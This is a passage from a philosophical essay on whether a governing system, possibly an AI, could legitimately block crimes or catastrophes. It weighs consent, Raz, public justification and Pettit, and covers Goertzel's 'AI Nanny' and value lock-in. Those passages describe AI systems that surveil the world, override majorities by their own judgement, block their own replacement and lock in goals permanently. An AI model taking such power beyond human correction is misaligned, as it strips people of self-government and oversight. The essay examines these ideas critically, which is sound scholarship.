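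None of these governments confined itself to preventing grave harm. The Inquisition pursued converts who kept Jewish customs, and the Church banned Copernicus's book. Their records therefore can't show that a ban on murder causes stagnation, and Japan, which has one of the world's lowest murder rates and produces a great many patents, gives some reason to think it doesn't. The studies are better evidence about the effects of enforcement methods. Spain's inquisitors relied on secret denunciations, and even a system that banned only grave harms might do some of the same damage if it recruited informers or left people unsure what it was looking for.

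### Keeping exploration alive

People who favour prevention can correctly answer that a dead civilisation explores nothing, but how much this justifies depends on the size of the danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that ends all exploration is one in 1,000 each year. Over the next 500 years, people could expect about 394 years of exploration. A system that removed nine-tenths of the danger would raise this to about 488 years, so people would learn more overall as long as the system slowed their learning by less than 19 per cent. If the yearly danger were only one in 100,000, the system would have to slow learning by less than about 0.2 per cent to be worth having on this measure alone.

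| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected years without the system | Expected years with it | Slowdown at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 394 | 488 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 498.8 | 499.9 | 0.2% |

Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth. The calculation also counts only learning, though the people the system saved would have other reasons to be grateful.

A second answer is that a short list of prohibitions still permits nearly everything. Under a system that blocked only mass killing, Baker and McConnell could have married, Sony could have sold its recorder, and the protesters could have sat where they liked. This answers most of the examples that Rich and Marlinspike give, but some people have had to kill to end an injustice. The enslaved people of Haiti won their freedom in a bloody war between 1791 and 1804. A system that prevented all killing and maiming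 would have stopped their masters from killing and maiming too, and slavery could hardly have lasted without that violence. But this assumes that the people who wrote the list in 1791 would have counted slaves among the victims. If they had not, the system would have protected the masters and stopped the revolt.

Legislators could also make each prohibition expire unless they renewed it. The argument for this is strong because criminal statutes are hard to repeal. As a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy explains, a committee chairman, a minority in the Senate or a governor can stop a repeal that a majority wants. With an expiry date, they could block the prohibition's renewal instead. American experience with expiry dates is mixed, though, because officials who are used to a power usually find a reason to keep it. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it gave 16 surveillance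 provisions an end date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Legislators eventually revise most laws. Custers cites Dutch figures showing that the average law is amended every five years and that abolished laws had lasted about 25 years. An expiry period of ten or twenty years for a blocking device would therefore not be unusually short.

A government could test a device in a few towns first, or leave some places without it. People could then compare the two, as Americans compared Colorado, which legalised marijuana in 2012, with its neighbours. This is a sensible way to settle borderline cases such as assisted dying. It wouldn't work for engineered plagues, because they would spread beyond the test area. If a government left a town unprotected against murder as an experiment, it would have to justify the deaths to the victims' families.

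*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a still more modest recommendation. It argues that legislators are bad at predicting technology, so they should mostly hold off and let judges apply general rules to disputes as they arise. This approach would have worked very well for the video recorder. But judges can rule only after a dispute arises, and the first harm from the most dangerous technologies might be so severe that no court is left to hear the case.

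### When nobody can correct the rule

All of these answers assume that somebody can still change the rules. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill discusses the possibility that nobody could because of value lock-in, an event after which one set of values prevails for an extremely long time. If the powerful people of 1700 had locked in their values, slavery might still be legal everywhere.

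Past rulers couldn't prevent change permanently, partly because rulers die and their successors disagree with them. Soldiers also refuse orders, subjects rebel, and foreign countries set a different example or invade. A sufficiently powerful governing system might remove all of these obstacles. A machine wouldn't die of old age or refuse to fire. It could stop a rebellion at the first meeting, and if it ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign countries. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals almost indefinitely by keeping many copies and checking them against one another for changes. Their argument depends on someone first building an AI that reliably pursues the goals it was given.

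A legal ban on change is much weaker than a governing system's power to prevent it. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that affects its protection of human dignity. But its last article allows the German people to adopt a new constitution, and they could do so even without that article. If a governing system blocked every attempt to replace it, citizens would be unable to change it even if all of them wanted to.

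People living under a mistaken rule might not want to change it. If a system only blocked acts, people could still complain, and a later generation might at least see what was wrong. But if a machine changed the mind of everyone who came close to opposing the rule, as the God Machine would do to its assembly, the rule would look more and more popular, and the machine would have altered the few people who might have discovered the mistake.

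MacAskill's worry applies more to some permanent rules than to others. Extinction is also permanent, and it leaves nobody to correct mistakes. So there is a stronger case for making a rule against exterminating humanity permanent than a rule against theft or blasphemy, because a society that wrongly permits theft can ban it later. Even with a permanent rule against extermination, someone has to decide which experiments are too dangerous, and those decisions will sometimes be wrong. It would be safer to make the aim of preventing extinction permanent and leave the particular prohibitions open to repeal.

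MacAskill acknowledges that to prevent lock-in, a society may have to lock something in, such as free speech or the right to amend the law, and then stop anyone from abolishing it. Anyone who could do that forever would make one of their own values permanent. But this would be a fairly small thing to lock in, since people who came to think it a mistake could still say so and could change every other rule they lived under.

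## What would give anyone the right to such power

Suppose engineers built a governing system that frightened nobody, blocked only grave wrongs, and dropped any rule that turned out to be a mistake. The engineers would still have no obvious right to switch it on, just as the moot court had no right to collect the thief's fine.

In *Lecture I* (2024), which is about the power of online platforms and AI systems, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that using power for good ends doesn't settle whether it is used properly or whether the right people hold it. His example is the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Its decisions often seem reasonable to him, and its procedures impeccable, but he thinks it has no authority to govern because it exists only by Facebook's own decision. He accepts that unaccountable power may sometimes be the only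 way to meet a grave and urgent threat, but says such emergencies should be rare.

Political philosophers have mostly asked what entitles a state to issue commands and punish people who disobey. Lazar shows that this question is too narrow by imagining a city called Pre-Emptopolis, whose residents spend most of their time in an online world. The designers of that world have removed every option they disapprove of. Theft and assault are impossible, so there are no laws to obey or punishments to fear, but the residents can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. Lazar concludes that the basic question is about the right to govern, meaning the right to settle, apply and enforce a community's norms. If someone has that right, the people they govern have a duty not to resist their rule, though they may resist a particular decision.

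A system that made murder impossible would need the same right. At least four accounts of legitimacy might justify that right. The hardest test for each is an infallible and benevolent system, because nobody could object that it makes mistakes or has bad motives.

### Consent

According to the consent account, someone may rule a person only if that person has freely agreed to it. John Locke defended this view in 1689, arguing that people are naturally free and equal. On this view, even an infallible system would have a right to govern only those who agreed to it, however much good it did everyone else.

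The main objection to consent theory is that people tend not to consent expressly to any authority, and Coke (2018) finds that consent theorists struggle to overcome this. Locke answered that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language can't really choose to leave. He compared Locke's view to saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea. Under a world government, even a rich person who speaks several languages would have no other country to move to.

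Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to under fair conditions. Cynthia Stark argues that this hypothetical consent can't give anyone a duty to obey but can make a government legitimate. An infallible system would do well by this standard, since sensible people might accept protection from poisoners. But a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if any sensible patient would have agreed, and it isn't obvious why a government should be freer to override a refusal.

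Power over minds makes consent less reliable. A system that could delete a murderous intention could also delete an objection to its own rule. Everyone might then sincerely agree to the system, but their agreement would be worthless because the system had produced it. People would have to consent before the system had any access to their minds, and be able to withdraw their consent later.

### Better reasons than your own

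The legal philosopher Raz argues in *The Problem of Authority* that an authority can justify subjecting people's will to its own by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Under this "service conception", someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by trying to follow their instructions than by working things out for yourself, and if acting correctly in the matter is more important than deciding for yourself.

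A laboratory's safety officer is an example. A new chemist has good reason to avoid fires, but she knows less about solvents than the officer, so she will do so more reliably by following his instructions than by relying on her own judgement. So when he tells her to move a bottle, she should move it rather than weigh his instruction against her own opinion about where it should go.

An infallible system would pass this test so easily that many philosophers are suspicious of the test. In *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz argues that Raz's test doesn't capture the conditions under which a democracy is legitimate. He objects that the test can't deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds this objection more powerful than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may command, because Raz has described some.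 For example, an infallible matchmaker might know whom you should marry, but this may be something you should decide for yourself, even if you decide badly. That limit wouldn't stop the dictator from forbidding murder, because whether to commit murder isn't something people should decide for themselves.

Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The condition is useful against a system that is merely claimed to be infallible. The chemist can compare the officer's advice with the laboratory's record of fires. A claim that a system had prevented 10,000 murders would be harder to check, because none of the murders happened.

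People also have different duties under the service conception. Someone who would never kill anyone gains nothing by following an order not to, so the system may have no authority over her on that subject. This is harmless in the case of murder, but Coke worries that Raz's account would justify people in choosing which rules to obey. An experienced toxicologist might correctly decide that the rules about storing poisons didn't apply to her.

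But the main difficulty is that Raz's account explains the authority of instructions, and a preventive system needn't issue any. When a device knocks a cup out of a man's hand, it gives him no instruction to obey. Even if he ought to have followed the system's advice, that alone doesn't show that the system may use force because he didn't.

### Reasons that everyone can accept

Another way to justify power is to give everyone living under it a reason they can accept. In John Rawls's version, as Lazar summarises it, the state may coerce its citizens only under a constitution whose essentials they cannot reasonably reject. Being right isn't enough to justify coercion on this account, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and about who the experts are. The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

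An infallible system would pass this test if it only prevented poisonings, since hardly anyone could reasonably insist on living where neighbours are allowed to poison one another. It would fail if it imposed its view of assisted dying, even if that view was correct, because people could still reasonably reject it.

This account makes it easy to ignore actual people. Levitov (2010), in *Legitimacy beyond Consent*, observes that supporters and critics both tend to treat public justification as abstract reasoning about what could be justified, and people's real beliefs as secondary. A powerful enough machine could work out by itself what nobody could reasonably reject, and impose it without speaking to anyone.

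Democratic accounts require rulers to get authorisation from the people they rule. Lazar thinks that authority has to come from the community, through democratic procedures, because people are equals and have an interest in shaping their shared life. Someone who settles disputed moral questions for everybody else without their authorisation treats his judgement as if it counted for more than theirs. An infallible machine's judgement would be better than theirs, but people who live under rules it chose for them haven't governed themselves, even if they would have chosen the same rules.

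The main objection to democracy is that majorities can be cruel. A vote to arrest gay couples doesn't seem to give the police any right to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes a long disagreement about whether legitimacy depends only on procedures or also on the values a government realises. If only procedures matter, a blundering parliament has a right to rule and a perfect machine has none. If results matter too, the parliament's blunders can count against it, but anyone who takes this view has to explain how many deaths the parliament may cause before the machine should take over.

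A community could avoid part of this problem by voting to use the machine and keeping the right to switch it off. Lazar's account would probably allow that. He also thinks people who have authorised a government have less reason to complain about its honest mistakes if it followed proper procedures. The engineers who switched on their system without asking could not use that defence.

### Power that people can control

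In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Philip Pettit argues that a government may interfere in people's lives without dominating them if those people share effective and equal control over it. A ruler who happens to do what people want is not under their control, because their influence must work whether he likes it or not. Pettit suggests a "tough luck" test. If the council places a rubbish tip near your house, you should be able to see it as bad luck, with no reason to suspect that somebody with power over you was acting on a will you couldn't check.

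On Pettit's account, even an infallible and benevolent system would have no right to its power unless people could overrule it, because otherwise it would be their master. This is close to Sparrow's objection to the God Machine. But people will sometimes overrule the system when it is right, so anyone who agrees with Pettit has to accept some preventable murders.

Lazar objects that nobody can eliminate the possibility of domination, and that it would be undesirable to try. He also thinks Pettit combines several concerns in one ideal. Lazar understands liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Under a system certain never to interfere wrongly, that risk would be zero, so by his standard people would be no less free. He would still reject an unauthorised system because it would violate equality and self-determination. In practice the two views differ less than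 they seem to, because nobody could be certain that the risk was zero.

Lazar wants people to be able to resist their rulers if everything else fails. Laws make this possible more or less by accident, because a legislature has to publish a law if it wants people to follow it, and people can break it openly. A system that blocks acts works just as well in secret, so its designers would have to deliberately make resistance possible. They could, for instance, publish a record of every blocked act and put public meetings beyond the system's reach.

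### Limits on preventive force

Even a government with a perfect right to rule may not lock people up however it likes. The Oxford criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner have tried to set limits on preventive coercion. According to the university's *Preventive Justice Project*, they surveyed the coercive powers, especially detention, that states have taken in the name of prevention, and reassessed what justifies and constrains them. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), they accept that the state has a duty to protect people, but hold that it also has a duty of justice, which includes treating them as responsible agents.

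For detention, this means the state must prove a substantial danger of serious harm and detain someone only as a last resort. The detained person must have a lawyer, a chance to dispute the evidence, and regular reviews. Because detention is not punishment, the conditions may be no harsher than security requires. If officials detained the virologist who had decided to release a pathogen, they could keep her away from laboratories and unsupervised equipment, but they would have no reason to take away her books or put her in a cell with convicted murderers.

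Even if the system were infallible and had no trouble with proof, the virologist would still deserve a hearing and an explanation. Judges would also need hearings to check whether the system was as infallible as its designers said, and they would have to keep holding them because the system may have changed since the last one.

Punishing the virologist in advance would be worse. In *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, Zedner argues that punishment before any wrongdoing violates the presumption of innocence and denies people "the chance to remain innocent". Christopher New argued in 1992 that such punishment could be acceptable if the authorities knew beyond doubt that someone would commit a crime. Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that respect for people requires leaving them the chance to do right.

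A governing system that could block every crime would undermine New's argument in a different way. If the system is certain to stop a murder, there will be no future murder to punish anyone for.

Zedner and Ashworth warn in *The rise and restraint of the preventive state* that growing demands for protection have led states to adopt increasingly coercive measures, which have seriously harmed civil liberties. A government that offered perfect safety would probably increase those demands, because people who stop worrying about murder may start to worry about burglary.

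### Four designs

Someone who wanted to give a governing system as little power as possible might build one that blocked only catastrophes, such as engineered plagues and nuclear explosions. That purpose would be the easiest to justify to everyone, because nobody can reasonably demand the freedom to destroy a city. But to find out what to block, the system might also have to watch everyone, as in Bostrom's surveillance proposal, and people can reasonably object to that even though nearly everyone would agree to the blocking.

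In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a much more powerful but temporary system. It would be as much smarter than people as people are than apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would help abolish disease and scarcity, and prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Until then, people could work out how to create that AI safely.

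Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets fewer and less capable people do more damage, and that human beings will become less able to keep watch. He thinks a limited AI would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman one that would reliably do good. He also rejects permanent restrictions on technology. But according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making the limited AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that a fully friendly AI poses. If they are right, there is little reason to build the limited AI first.

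The Nanny has two features that look democratic, although the majority would never vote. Its design would strongly discourage it from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, but the Nanny would predict that opposition and decide for itself whether it was strong enough. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who believed that it was misinterpreting its goals. Goertzel accepts that one party might install the system "without asking everybody else's permission", which would fail the consent and democratic accounts.

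Raz's account is more favorable to the Nanny than Pettit's, as long as people could tell that it gave good instructions. Goertzel imagines someone noticing a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny starts work, when nobody can undo the mistake, and his entire reply is "Oops." Even with a two-hundred-year limit, most of the people who suffered from the mistake would not live to see it end. Goertzel also suggests that people might launch the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more years if they weren't ready, so the end date isn't firm.

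Robert Nozick took nearly the opposite approach in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that one kind of society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. So he proposed a framework in which people would be free to found communities, join any that would have them, and leave when they liked. A community could ban alcohol, private property or rude novels, but the central power could not. It would do little except prevent attacks, settle disputes between communities and protect the right to leave.

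Nozick also thought that if the public used preventive restraint, locking up people who seemed dangerous but had done nothing, it would have to compensate them, perhaps by housing them in a fenced area with resort hotels and recreational facilities. The expense is one advantage of this requirement, because officials might detain fewer people if they had to pay for such housing.

People who could easily leave but choose to stay have come closer to consenting than Hume's peasant did. But according to Survey & Range, a blog that groups Nozick's framework with several similar schemes, consent greatly complicates them. One complication is children, who Nozick said must somehow learn about other communities, though he admitted that their own community might not want them to.

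The blogger Scott Alexander tries to address this in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard gives groups of like-minded people ships and empty islands, where they can live by almost any rules they choose. A central power called UniGov prevents wars, stops communities from harming one another with pollution, and keeps out media that a community doesn't want. It also enforces strict laws on raising children. Every child must take a class from a UniGov representative, who describes the other communities and explains how to leave. An atheist daughter of conservative Christians can get a free flight out from a UniGov embassy, just as an adult can.

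If anyone coerces her to stay, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Alexander is presumably exaggerating, but a real government with that policy would punish thousands of people for what one family did, including the other children it was meant to protect. Nobody in the story chose UniGov. The wizard created it, much as Facebook created its Oversight Board. Its citizens are extremely patriotic about it, but only because Alexander stipulates that they are.

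He also doubts that the right to leave is worth as much as its supporters think. Americans can easily move to another state and fairly easily leave the country, but few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs and friends. Someone may stay in a community that treats her badly so she can be near her mother. A right to leave is still better than none, but staying is weak evidence of consent.

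### Someone who cannot leave or complain

A simulated person who can feel would be worse off than the atheist daughter under all of these designs. The computer's owner is in the position of the designers of Pre-Emptopolis. He decides what his prisoner can see, say and do, and may be able to make her stop wanting to escape.

A system that blocked only catastrophes would ignore the torture of one simulated person, and might ignore the torture of a thousand if its rules didn't count them as people. The AI Nanny has to consider what a majority of *humans* would oppose. It might create victims, as Yudkowsky fears, by simulating people to predict their objections.

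Nozick's framework would give the simulated person a right to leave, but she couldn't use it. She has no way to leave on her own, and may not know that there is anywhere else to go. Copying her to a computer in a kinder community wouldn't necessarily free her, because if the original program kept running, there would be two people, one of them still imprisoned.

Alexander's Archipelago comes closest to helping, because UniGov already protects children who don't know they can leave. It could also send its representatives into computers and pause any program whose inhabitants asked for help. But a simulated person, unlike a child, may be invisible to everyone except her owner, so UniGov would need something like Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector. It would also have to decide what to do about a prisoner whose owner had programmed her to say she was happy.

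The four accounts of legitimacy have similar trouble. A simulated person can't freely consent to anything if her owner can rewrite her wishes. Giving her a vote would be risky, because her owner could make a million copies of her to win an election. An independent guardian who could demand an inspection and challenge the result on her behalf would be more useful. Courts already appoint guardians for small children. For Pettit's purposes, the guardian must not depend on the goodwill of the owner or of the governing system.

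### The six cases again

The accounts disagree more about who should hold power than about particular people. The table below lists the strongest measures each account could reasonably support. It assumes a system that can reliably block acts, and a public law against murder and the torture of anyone who can feel, including a simulated person. Anyone may try to persuade any of the six or stop a poisoning that is about to happen, so neither requires a right to govern.

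| Case | Consent | Raz's service conception | Public or democratic justification | Pettit's popular control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daydreamer | Persuade; alter his mind only if he asks for treatment | Persuade | Persuade | Persuade |
| Intender | Persuade; watch or restrain him only under rules he accepted | Persuade, and order him to drop the plan | Persuade; watch on good evidence; restrain as a last resort | The same, if he can challenge it independently |
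| Buyer | Obstruct; restrain or punish under rules he accepted | Order him to stop; obstruct | Watch and obstruct; restrain if obstruction would fail; punish after a trial | The same, if he can challenge it independently |
| Novelist | Persuade | Persuade | Persuade | Persuade |
| Player | Persuade | Persuade | Persuade; perhaps restrict public sale of the game | The same, if players can contest the restriction |
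| Simulator | Obstruct if the neighbour can feel; punish under rules he accepted | Order him to stop; obstruct if the neighbour can feel | Watch on good evidence; obstruct; punish if he was at fault | The same, if a guardian can act for the neighbour |

Except in an emergency like that of the terrorist and the stun grenade, only consent could justify altering someone's mind. Reasonable people could otherwise reject a government that edited their intentions. Pettit's account gives a further reason to forbid it, since people can't control a system that can change what they want from it. Even consent would justify treatment only if the person was free to refuse.

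The simulator is the only one of the six who might not know what he is doing, since he can only guess whether the neighbour feels the poison. An infallible system could tell him, and on Raz's account he should then trust its answer over his own guess. But he would first need good reason to think the answer was right, and nobody can yet check that.
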